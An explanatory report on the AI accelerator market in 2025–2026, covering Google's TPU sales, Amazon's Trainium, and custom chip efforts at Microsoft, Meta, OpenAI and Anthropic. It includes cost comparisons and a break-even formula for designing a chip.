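Google has rented out TPUs through its cloud since 2018. Some customers were competitors. Apple, for example, trained the server version of its 2024 language model on 8,192 fourth-generation TPUs. But customers could use TPUs only in Google's data centres.

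Anthropic's orders changed the scale of the TPU business. In October 2025 the company announced an agreement for up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to start up in 2026. In April 2026 it added "multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity", expected from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* cites Broadcom's filing for the size of the second deal and confirms that it is in addition to the first gigawatt.

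At a million chips per gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts would power 3.5 million TPUs. Even at Ironwood's speed, these would amount to about 8 million H100-equivalents, twice the total TPU capacity at the end of 2025. Newer chips should do more with the same power. The companies have agreed to the 3.5 gigawatts, but installing it may take years.

Later that month Google said it would also deliver TPUs to a select group of customers for their own data centres. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai gave the example of trading firms, which run demanding AI workloads and want the hardware on their own premises. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, expected a small part of the revenue from these deliveries in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. Google's backlog of cloud orders nearly doubled that quarter to $462 billion, partly because it now included TPU hardware, although ordinary cloud contracts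 still made up most of it.

By September, Google was offering TPUs in three ways: rental in its cloud, direct sale to customers including Anthropic, and sale through a joint venture with the investment company Blackstone. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, listed them at an investor conference, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. In October Google added Oracle, which will start installing TPUs in 2027 and be the first hyperscaler outside Google to offer them, according to 凤凰网.

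*Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that cloud revenue rose by 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Kurian said on the earnings call that Google had over 100 significant TPU customers. Less than two weeks later, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) put the number at "nearly 100". The difference is trivial, but neither figure shows how much of the business depends on Anthropic, which probably buys more than most of the others combined.

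Meta may be another large customer. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was in talks to spend billions of dollars on TPUs for its own data centres from 2027. In February 2026 it reported that Meta had agreed to rent TPUs from Google in the meantime.

Morgan Stanley, cited by IEEE ComSoc, forecasts outside sales of TPU systems at 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 (worth $84 billion) and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, which need about 0.8 gigawatts at roughly a kilowatt per chip. Two such quarters would total 1.6 gigawatts, and outside sales would take less than a fifth of that. This fits with Ghoshal (2026), who reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google keeps most of its chips for itself.

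Spread over four quarters, the 3.2 gigawatts forecast for 2027 equals the entire rate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom would have to double that rate to leave Google with as many chips for its own data centres as it gets now, or somewhat less than double it if each new chip draws more power.

Google sells TPUs even though it is short of computing power. One reason is that the buyer provides the building, the electricity and most of the money, which Google would otherwise have to find on top of capital spending of $195–205 billion in 2026. Another, according to Pichai, is that larger volumes bring economies of scale and help to pay for the next generation. They should also give Google more weight with TSMC and the memory makers. But every TPU in a customer's building uses wafers and memory that could have gone into one for Google.

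### Is a TPU cheaper than an Nvidia GPU?

Kurian told the conference in September that Google offered 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference, and that this set it apart from other providers. Neither number is evidence that TPUs beat Nvidia's current systems. Alphabet had used the same 80% figure in April to compare the 8i with Google's previous generation, and the 2.7 figure probably comes from a similar comparison.

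Google Cloud also publishes results from customers. The trading firm Citadel Securities ran research workloads two to four times as fast on Ironwood at 30% lower cost. Lightricks, which makes video software, completed 40% more training steps a day after moving its code to TPUs. These are real workloads, but Google chose which customers to present. It also does not say what hardware they used before, and a gain over a GPU from 2020 would not show how TPUs compare with the GPUs available in 2026.

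SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that an Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less to own and run than a Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. The firm does not sell chips, but its estimate comes from a model of component prices and power bills and does not measure how much work each chip completes. The gap is smaller for outside customers, who also pay Google's profit margin.

Specifications allow a rough comparison of performance. An Ironwood pod performs 42.5 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) and draws nearly 10 megawatts. A GB200 rack performs 0.36 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 4-bit, and draws about 120 kilowatts.

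| Peak operations per second for each kilowatt | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood pod | 4.3 quadrillion | 4.3 quadrillion |
| GB200 rack | 3.0 quadrillion | 6.0 quadrillion |

Ironwood has no faster mode for 4-bit numbers, so the better machine depends on the format the model uses, even after accounting for price. Morgan Stanley's forecast works out at about $26 billion per gigawatt of TPU systems. In November 2025 Jensen Huang put Nvidia's share of a gigawatt data centre at around $30 billion for Blackwell, and higher for Rubin. At those prices, a unit of peak 8-bit computing power costs about 40% less on Ironwood than on Blackwell, while a unit of 4-bit costs about a fifth more. Peak figures also leave out time spent waiting for memory. Nvidia has since moved ahead on memory speed, with Rubin reading its memory at about 22 terabytes a second, three times as fast as Ironwood.

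Profit margins show Google's advantage more clearly. Suppose, for illustration, that Broadcom earns a 50% gross margin on a TPU. Google then pays $2 for each dollar of production cost. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell TPU systems at a 30% margin, which would bring the price for an outside buyer to $2.86 (2 ÷ 0.7). Nvidia's customers pay an average of $3.97. A TPU could therefore do considerably less work per dollar of production cost than a GPU and still be the cheaper choice for Google. An outside buyer saves less and has to weigh that saving against the expense of moving its software.

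### Software

TPUs cannot run programs written for CUDA. A compiler called XLA translates a model into a plan for moving numbers through the chip, and it works best when it knows the size of every matrix in advance. If the sizes keep changing, XLA may have to recompile, which causes delays. JAX, Google's own framework, suits this approach, and most of the best-tested TPU software uses it. Most developers outside Google write in PyTorch, which for years ran on TPUs only through an extra layer that sometimes behaved differently from standard PyTorch and made bugs hard to find.

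Google is trying to remove this obstacle. Its TorchTPU software runs PyTorch models on TPUs with standard syntax, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, also support TPUs. Pichai said in July that customers could now move work between GPUs and TPUs. That should be true for models built from standard parts, but a company with hand-written CUDA kernels still has to write and tune new ones for TPUs, and Lightricks moved its whole codebase to JAX to get its gains. Frontier labs can do this work, so software mainly limits TPU adoption among smaller customers.

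### Few places to rent, and a supplier that competes with its customers

A company unhappy with its GPU provider can move its software to dozens of others, but for most of the TPU's history, users could rent it only from Google. Oracle's TPU capacity will not arrive before 2027. Google has also made an agreement with Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider, according to Haranas. The narrow market also affects buyers, because a used TPU system would be harder to sell or borrow against than a rack of GPUs that every AI cloud knows how to operate.

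Large customers also have reason to be cautious about how Google divides scarce computing power. Pichai told an analyst in April that Google starts with what its own researchers need to develop frontier models. A competing lab that rents TPUs therefore comes after Gemini, Google's family of models, when chips run short. Buying the hardware avoids this problem for chips already delivered, but the lab still depends on Google for the next generation.

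Anthropic has accepted that risk on a very large scale, but it limits its dependence by also using Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium. It is an unusual customer because Google owned about 14% of it by early 2025 and so profits from its success, a tie that OpenAI lacks.

Oracle had less reason than most cloud companies to hesitate over offering TPUs, because it designs no accelerator of its own. Amazon and Microsoft design their own and compete with Google for the same cloud customers. Neither has much reason to offer TPUs unless those customers begin to insist on them, so two of the largest clouds are closed to Google's chips.

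## Amazon's Trainium: a custom accelerator built around one large customer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, rents out its own accelerator, called Trainium. Each chip is cheaper and less powerful than the Nvidia GPUs it competes with, so Amazon installs more of them. One customer, Anthropic, uses most of the supply.

### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium3

In January 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip start-up, for a reported $350 million. Annapurna first designed Nitro cards, which take over networking, storage and security work from a server's main processor, and then Graviton, a general-purpose processor. Its first AI chip, Inferentia, entered service in 2019. Like Google's first TPU, it used ordinary memory and could only run models that had already been trained.

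Trainium followed in 2022 with high-bandwidth memory and the ability to train models. Despite its name, it now also does most of Amazon's inference. Trainium2 became generally available in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. Trainium3, which TSMC makes on its 3 nm process, is the generation shipping in late 2026.

### Memory bandwidth per dollar

A Trainium2 has two-thirds of an H100's arithmetic speed but 87% of its memory bandwidth (2.9 terabytes a second), and it costs Amazon less than a fifth of an H100's price. It therefore offers over four times as much memory bandwidth per dollar, which suits inference.

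Trainium3 competes mainly with the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks. Amazon links up to 144 Trainium3 chips into one "UltraServer". A full UltraServer has the same 8-bit arithmetic speed and memory capacity as the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack, and 22% more memory bandwidth.

The table compares single chips. The hourly costs cover owning and running each chip and come from EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), which reports on a SemiAnalysis test. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.

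| | Trainium3 | B300 | Trainium3's cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $1.05 | $2.31 | |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.9 | 8 | 26% lower |
| 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 2.52 | 5 | 10% lower |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 9% lower |
| 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 2.52 | 15 | 2.7 times as high |

### When the saving disappears

A Trainium3 costs 45% as much per hour as a B300, so it is cheaper to use for any task on which it does more than 45% as much work per hour. On a task limited by memory bandwidth, it should do 61% as much. A buyer would then need about 1,630 Trainium3 chips to replace 1,000 B300s, and would pay $15 million a year instead of $20.2 million.

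Trainium3's saving is much smaller for training in 8-bit arithmetic, at only 10%. Spreading a model over twice as many chips also increases the traffic between them, and if the chips lose an extra tenth of their time to that traffic, the two systems cost the same. Trainium3 offers no saving on work limited by 4-bit arithmetic.

The cost of software work can also cancel the saving. Ten engineers at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million, about what the buyer of 1,630 chips saves on memory-limited work. With a fleet 500 times as large, the saving grows to $2.6 billion a year, and even a thousand such engineers would cost only about a fifth of that. This is why Trainium makes most sense for a very large customer.

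Power matters most at sites that cannot get more of it. A gigawatt supports roughly 500,000 B300s if each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack and cooling. Matching their output on memory-limited work within the same gigawatt would take 816,000 Trainium3 chips, each needing no more than about 1.2 kilowatts. Nvidia's finance chief estimates that a gigawatt data centre earns nearly $50 billion a year, so losing just 5% of output would cost about as much as the cheaper chips save. Her estimate is probably high, but at half that revenue, a shortfall of about 10% would still cancel the savings.

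### Trainium3 in an agent benchmark

SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark tests accelerators by replaying real coding-agent sessions. The first set came from 393 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*. The median request contained about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300 system, because it did 4% more work, the figure in EconoTimes' headline, at about 45% of the cost. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 beat every accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin at every response speed tested.

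Trainium3 outperformed the B300 with only 61% of its bandwidth, so the result must owe a lot to how well each system uses its hardware. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 reaches its full memory speed even when it moves data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. But the 2.28 figure is the best point on a curve, and better software could bring the B300 closer to its specifications. If both chips used all their bandwidth, Trainium3's advantage per dollar would be about 1.35-fold.

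Trainium3 was slower to start answering. At peak performance, nine out of ten requests got their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on Nvidia's system. Reading a long prompt takes mostly arithmetic, and the test ran its model in a 4-bit format, where Trainium3 is weakest.

Amazon submitted the results itself, and Annapurna's engineers helped validate SemiAnalysis' more detailed hardware tests. The benchmark also uses the owner's costs, not rental prices. Based on Amazon's financial results, AWS kept 39% of its revenue as operating income in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, a chip that costs its owner $1.05 an hour would rent for about $1.72, and a company able to run B300s at $2.31 an hour would pay less per unit of bandwidth than if it rented the Amazon chip. Large customers presumably negotiate much lower rents.

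### Anthropic and Project Rainier

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023 and had committed $8 billion by November 2024, when Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner. Anthropic said then that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium, contributing to Amazon's Neuron software for the chip, and working with Annapurna on future generations. Anthropic can have had little influence on Trainium2's hardware, because Amazon unveiled the chip only two months after the first investment. Its influence on Trainium3 and Trainium4 is probably much greater. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic was closely involved in design decisions and valued memory bandwidth per dollar for its reinforcement learning plans.

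Project Rainier, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, has its largest site near New Carlisle, Indiana. It opened in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, grouped into UltraServers of 64. Amazon said the cluster had more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. Its computing power equals that of about 330,000 H100s, which roughly 130,000 Blackwell GPUs could match in 8-bit arithmetic.

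Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips, inside and outside Rainier, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had shipped by then. If Amazon was right, Anthropic was using at least 71% of them.

*Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference and for the "rollouts" of reinforcement learning. In a rollout, the model attempts a task many times, and the developer then adjusts its weights to favour the better attempts. Although these attempts are part of training, the chip is running inference, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. Chen and Patel think Trainium has historically been less suited to research training, where engineers keep changing the model's architecture and need software that can handle every variation.

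### OpenAI, smaller customers and revenue

Converge Digest reports that Anthropic has since committed to up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI to about 2 gigawatts that will start to arrive in 2027. Anthropic's share of these 7 gigawatts is again 71%, though it may take less than the full 5. OpenAI's order adds a second large customer but doesn't make Trainium much less dependent on Anthropic. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, so it is a shareholder in both of its main Trainium customers.

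Amazon depends on Anthropic more than the reverse, since Anthropic also has agreements for Google's TPUs that cover at least 4.5 gigawatts. If a Trainium generation disappointed, Anthropic could move some work elsewhere, but Amazon would struggle to find another customer as large. Amazon's stake in Anthropic partly offsets this risk, because it profits from Anthropic's growth on any chip. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its Anthropic investments, which was more than three times AWS's operating income.

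Amazon (2026) also lists Uber, Pinterest and a number of start-ups as Trainium customers. Amazon's chip business passed $20 billion in annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and $25 billion in the second, and was more than doubling each year. These totals include Graviton and Nitro, so Trainium's revenue is lower. They are also hard to compare with Nvidia's revenue, because Amazon earns rent on a chip over several years, while Nvidia records the full price when it sells one.

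On the October 2026 earnings call, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than 20-fold in a year. 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026) reports that customers also wanted Trainium outside AWS and that Amazon intends to offer it there in late 2027. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, trace this plan to a reorganisation in December 2025 that moved Annapurna from AWS to a separate division under Peter DeSantis. They see other chip sellers' high margins as an opportunity for Amazon, which could charge twice its production cost and still be far below Nvidia's average of $3.97 per dollar of production cost.

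### The Neuron software

Trainium's software used to put off most developers. Amazon had connected PyTorch to its chips through the XLA compiler, which Google also uses. PyTorch normally runs each instruction as it comes, so a programmer can inspect the result immediately. Amazon's old system instead collected instructions and compiled them together, and it did not support PyTorch's standard tools for splitting work among chips. Researchers had to add special commands throughout their programs and relearn how to write a training loop.

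Some early customers also complained about performance and reliability. According to an internal Amazon document from July 2025, reported by Business Insider that November, the AI company Cohere found Trainium2 slower than Nvidia's H100 and had frequent service interruptions.

Amazon has responded with a new version, TorchNeuron, that runs PyTorch in the usual way. In principle, a programmer only has to change the device name from "cuda" to "neuron". Amazon hired the person who led Google's equivalent project for TPUs and uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated testing. Chen and Patel's team worked on Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks and liked the experience. But they hit a few bugs and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They preferred Amazon's profiler, the tool that shows where a program loses time, to Nvidia's and AMD's.

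A couple of weeks is too short to judge reliability over a training run that lasts months. Anthropic's use of Trainium to serve its paying customers is stronger evidence that the chips are dependable. But Anthropic has kernel engineers and direct access to Annapurna, which a start-up renting 16 chips lacks.

### Trainium3SR and Trainium4

At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, Amazon previewed Trainium3SR, a system for very fast answers. EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System With Ergo Output Up to 2,200 Tokens* (2026) explains that ordinary Trainium3 chips read the prompt and a separate Amazon chip generates the response. The second chip keeps its data in SRAM, fast memory on the processor itself.

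Amazon says the system can produce 2,200 tokens a second with Ergo, its new open-weight model. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token. At half a byte per weight, reading those 55 billion weights for each token would require about 60 terabytes a second of bandwidth, 12 times that of one Trainium3. SRAM is fast enough but holds little data, so a model of this size has to be spread over many chips.

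Amazon also raised its targets for Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) lists ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, up from six times in the 2025 targets, and five times the memory bandwidth, up from four. Memory capacity and the speed of links between chips will double, and up to 1,152 chips will work as one system. Amazon used AI agents to run hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use in under a week, which improved the efficiency of one important training circuit by 30%.

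These targets imply about 25 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and 24.5 terabytes a second of bandwidth, slightly more bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin. Amazon is therefore giving up much of its original approach. Arithmetic will grow twice as much as bandwidth, which should fix Trainium3's main weakness, and a chip this powerful is unlikely to be small or cheap. Amazon also promises twice the power efficiency. If that means 4-bit operations per watt, each chip would draw five times as much power as a Trainium3 at full speed.

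### Still a large buyer of Nvidia's GPUs

At the same conference, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said AWS had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more over the next two years (Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). That day AWS began renting out Vera Rubin systems, which it says have two and a half times the inference performance of the GB300 generation.

Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, 2026), or about 2.25 million a year. If a million of them are Nvidia's, the other 1.25 million or so would be mostly Trainium. A Trainium3 counts as 1.27 H100-equivalents and a Blackwell GPU as about 2.5, so Nvidia would still supply around 60% of the computing power that AWS adds, and its share would grow as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

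Amazon's supply of wafers and memory limits how far it can shift this balance. Supply-chain reports from September 2026 say Annapurna has obtained more 3 nm capacity at TSMC but do not give an amount.

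## Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI: when designing a chip pays

Google and Amazon have each installed more than a million of their own accelerators. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have made fewer or are only starting. Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes ten thousand or a million, so the case for designing one depends mainly on volume.

### How many chips repay the design

Let F be the cost of developing a custom chip, c the cost of producing each one, p the price of the Nvidia chip that the company would otherwise buy, and r the custom chip's performance relative to Nvidia's. N custom chips cost F + cN. They do the work of rN Nvidia chips, which would have cost r·p·N. The two sums are equal when:

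N = F / (r·p − c)

For illustration, assume that F is $1 billion, p is $30,000, r is 0.6 and c is $10,000. The first figure is in line with a Reuters report from February 2025, in which industry sources put a single version of an ambitious chip at $500 million and said that software and supporting hardware could double the bill. Each custom chip then replaces $18,000 worth of Nvidia hardware and saves $8,000:

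N = $1 billion / (0.6 × $30,000 − $10,000) = 125,000 chips

A company that makes 300,000 of these chips comes out $1.4 billion ahead, while one that makes only 50,000 loses $600 million. If the chip is so slow that r falls to a third, each one costs as much as the Nvidia hardware it replaces, so the company never recovers its development cost, however many chips it makes.

Delays are expensive for this reason, since Nvidia's yearly releases lower r. If Nvidia's new chip costs the same as the old one, r falls as follows:

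| Nvidia's gain in performance during the delay | r | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | $8,000 | 125,000 |
| 25% | 0.48 | $4,400 | 227,000 |
| 50% | 0.40 | $2,000 | 500,000 |
| 80% | 0.33 | none | never |

Nvidia charges more for a new generation, which reduces the effect. Between the H100 and Blackwell, about two years apart, 8-bit arithmetic per dollar grew by roughly 8–24% a year. At that rate, a year's delay raises the break-even from 125,000 chips to between 150,000 and 220,000. The increase is larger for inference, because faster memory and rack-scale links have improved Nvidia's performance there by more than the gain in arithmetic speed.

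The formula leaves out electricity and the cost of moving software. It also assumes the company could have bought the Nvidia chips. During a shortage, some custom chips do work the company would otherwise have turned away. Those chips are worth what they earn, which may be far more than r·p.

### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft reportedly began work on an accelerator in 2019 and presented its first, Maia 100, in November 2023. At the same event, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared on stage with Jensen Huang and promised customers Nvidia's new H200 too (Fortune, 2023). A spokesperson would say only that the first servers were online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Reveals Custom 128-Core Arm Datacenter CPU, Massive Maia 100 GPU*.

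The Information reported in August 2026 that Microsoft had delayed the second version, Maia 200, the year before because early tests missed internal goals. Microsoft had since made only tens of thousands of the chips and used them in a small number of data centres. The first chips went to Iowa in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reports that the chips run the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, with models from OpenAI, Microsoft and open-source developers.

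Maia 200 reads its memory at about 7 terabytes a second. Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, reads at 8, so r would have been about 0.9 that year for work limited by memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin reads at 22, which lowers r to about a third. Rubin also costs more, so Maia 200's performance per dollar relative to Nvidia's has fallen less than these ratios suggest.

Microsoft says that Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than its existing systems. That would save 23 cents of every dollar Microsoft would otherwise have spent (1 − 1/1.3), so the chip would have to replace $4.3 billion worth of other hardware to recover a development cost of $1 billion. If Microsoft made 50,000 chips and each replaced $18,000 worth of hardware, the saving would be about $0.2 billion (23% of $0.9 billion), or a fifth of the development cost. The experience will also have helped with the chip's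 successor.

Microsoft announced that successor, Maia 300, on 12 October 2026 and plans to make it the main inference hardware for its own products from 2027. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) lists 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory and 18 terabytes a second of bandwidth, 2.5 times Maia 200's. Microsoft says a full rack will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. The new rack has twice as many chips, each with 2.5 times the bandwidth, which explains a factor of five. Much of the rest could come from new number formats that use fewer than three bits per value, so the chip reads fewer bytes for each token.

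Microsoft also promises about 40% more useful computing per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which it did not name. If it meant Nvidia's GB300 racks, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems have probably already overtaken it. Amazon says they have two and a half times the inference performance of the GB300 generation. Even if they used 50% more power, they would do about 67% more work per megawatt than the GB300.

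The planned volume is in dispute. In August The Information wrote that Microsoft was negotiating with TSMC for more than 300,000 chips for delivery in 2027 and ultimately wanted over a million. Brandsit's *Microsoft is preparing Maia 300* reports that Microsoft contested these figures. Two months later Microsoft said it would deploy potentially more than a million in 2027 alone, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026). Either number is well above the break-even in the example. The lower one is the safer guide, because The Information's source warned that component supplies and the talks with TSMC might hold Microsoft back. A rack of 96 chips draws 167 kilowatts, so 300,000 chips would need about half a gigawatt and a million about 1.7 gigawatts.

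In January 2026 Nadella said Microsoft would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD, according to Inside Telecom's *Microsoft Launches Maia 200 Chips to Cut Costs*. Converge Digest reported in March that Microsoft had its first Vera Rubin rack running, and in April that Nscale, a cloud company, had expanded a deal to supply Microsoft with more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs in Norway. At the assumed $10,000 each, even a million Maia chips would cost $10 billion, compared with the more than $175 billion Microsoft expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

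### Meta's MTIA

Meta first used its chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), for a narrower task, running the recommendation models that rank posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These models look up entries in very large tables and do relatively little arithmetic on each, so they need plenty of inexpensive memory more than peak speed. The first two versions of MTIA used the kind of memory found in phones instead of HBM.

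Reuters reported that Meta cancelled an in-house inference chip in 2022 after it did poorly in a small trial, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. Meta presented its first MTIA chip in 2023 and its second in 2024. By March 2025 it was testing a chip for training, but in February 2026 The Information reported that Meta had dropped its most advanced training design.

The inference chips have done better. Meta's engineers reported in 2025 that the second MTIA cut the total cost of running recommendation models by 44% compared with GPUs, and in March 2026 Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. It is unclear whether that is enough to repay a development cost of $1 billion. The second MTIA has about 18% of an H100's arithmetic speed. If each one replaces 18% of a $30,000 GPU, or $5,400, and saves 44% of that, Meta saves about $2,400 a chip and breaks even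 at about 420,000 chips. However, a chip this simple probably cost less than $1 billion to develop, and it may do better on recommendation models than its peak speed implies.

Designing chips for language models is harder for Meta than designing them for recommendation models, because it has to match Nvidia on memory bandwidth and on links between chips, and its earlier experience is of limited help. In March 2026 Meta had a third version of its chip, MTIA 300, in production for training recommendation models. It planned three more versions by the end of 2027, mainly for inference with generative AI. In April it committed to more than a gigawatt of custom chips with Broadcom.

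Meta still plans to use other companies' chips. In February 2026 it agreed to buy millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs from Nvidia over several years, in addition to its reported agreement to rent Google's TPUs.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI had started work on an inference chip with Broadcom by October 2024, according to Reuters. A year later the two companies announced plans for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators by the end of 2029. They presented the first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI says its own models helped take the chip from design to production in nine months. The project had been under way for longer than that, so the nine months presumably cover only the design OpenAI finally chose.

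Designing a chip faster could be worth more than designing it for less money. In the example, halving the development cost lowers the break-even volume by 62,500 chips, while avoiding a one-year delay, during which Nvidia improves by 25%, lowers it by about 100,000. With a shorter design period, the designers can also fit the chip to more recent models.

In June Jalapeño was still in the laboratory. Early samples ran at the intended speed and power, and OpenAI expected the chip to deliver substantially better performance per watt than the best existing hardware. According to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026), deployment is due to start at the end of 2026 with data-centre partners such as Microsoft. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's power, the first gigawatt would take 500,000 to 670,000 chips, at least four times the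 break-even volume in the example. OpenAI therefore faces a greater risk that the chip performs poorly or the money for the data centres runs out than that it has too little work for the chip.

OpenAI can also share the development cost. Nadella said in November 2025 that Microsoft had rights to use OpenAI's chip designs, and 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) reports that OpenAI may let other companies use its chips.

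Nvidia remains a much larger supplier for now. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems, three for inference and two for training, and it has a separate agreement with AMD. Jalapeño is also meant for inference, so OpenAI evidently doesn't expect its own chip to cover its needs soon.

### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it was building a chip design team, a plan the press first reported in April. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) describes this as a response to the shortage of processors. The company was hiring hardware and software engineers to design chips and models together, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*.

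Samsung is the reported manufacturing partner for an inference chip that Anthropic is co-designing (Martindale, 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*). 虎嗅网 adds that SK Hynix has been approached about memory. In November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the chips would train and run Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic had not disclosed how far along the designs were or when production would start.

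The team has 15 people and uses Claude for engineering and design work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*. Even at $1 million a year each, their pay would be a trivial part of a $1 billion programme. Headcount is a poor guide to the total cost because an outside partner usually does the physical design, as Broadcom does for Google, and the software and first production runs are also expensive.

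Anthropic's case differs from Microsoft's because it already has large agreements for TPUs and Trainium, and Mullick (2026), in *Anthropic to develop custom AI chips for Claude*, reports that it will keep using both alongside Nvidia's GPUs. The right value for p is therefore the price of the cheapest good alternative. If a TPU did the work of the Nvidia chip in the example for $25,000 instead of $30,000, the saving per custom chip would fall from $8,000 to $5,000 and the break-even would rise to 200,000 chips. Anthropic uses enough computing power to reach that volume, but it would gain less financially from its own chip than a company whose only alternative is Nvidia. Anthropic may value a new source of supply more than the saving, particularly if Samsung makes the chip and Anthropic does not have to queue at TSMC.

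### Buying from a start-up instead

A company can also leave the design to a start-up, which spreads the development cost over all its customers. Under the assumptions above, a buyer would save money from the first chip if the start-up charged less than $18,000 for a chip with 60% of the performance of Nvidia's. Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to 虎嗅网. Some hyperscalers invest in chip start-ups. Microsoft's venture fund, for example, has backed d-Matrix, which designs inference chips.

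Cerebras and Groq built chips that use on-chip SRAM instead of scarce HBM. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor reads its memory at about 21,000 terabytes a second, nearly a thousand times as fast as Rubin, but that memory holds only 44 gigabytes. Groq's first chip held 0.23 gigabytes, so a 40-gigabyte model had to be spread over about 175 chips.

OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028, reportedly for more than $10 billion. Amazon announced in March that it would install Cerebras machines to generate answers while its own Trainium chips processed the prompts. By December it was previewing Trainium3SR, which uses an Amazon chip to generate the answers. A start-up's largest customers can become its competitors once they know its idea works.

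Nvidia obtained the same technology through a deal with Groq for a reported $20 billion, almost three times Groq's September 2025 valuation of $6.9 billion. The licence was non-exclusive and Groq remained a separate company, but its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, left for Nvidia with other senior staff. In March 2026 Nvidia presented a rack based on Groq's design to work alongside Vera Rubin. Groq's cloud service continues, but buyers have one fewer independent supplier for future generations of chips.

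### Are custom chips mainly a bargaining tool?

Sceptics suspect that these programmes exist mainly to get better terms from Nvidia. This is plausible. A company that buys 500,000 GPUs a year at $30,000 each spends $15 billion, so a 7% discount for one year would cover the cost of a $1 billion programme even if it never produced a useful chip. Microsoft's record is also consistent with this, since it has kept Maia going for years at volumes too small to pay for the work.

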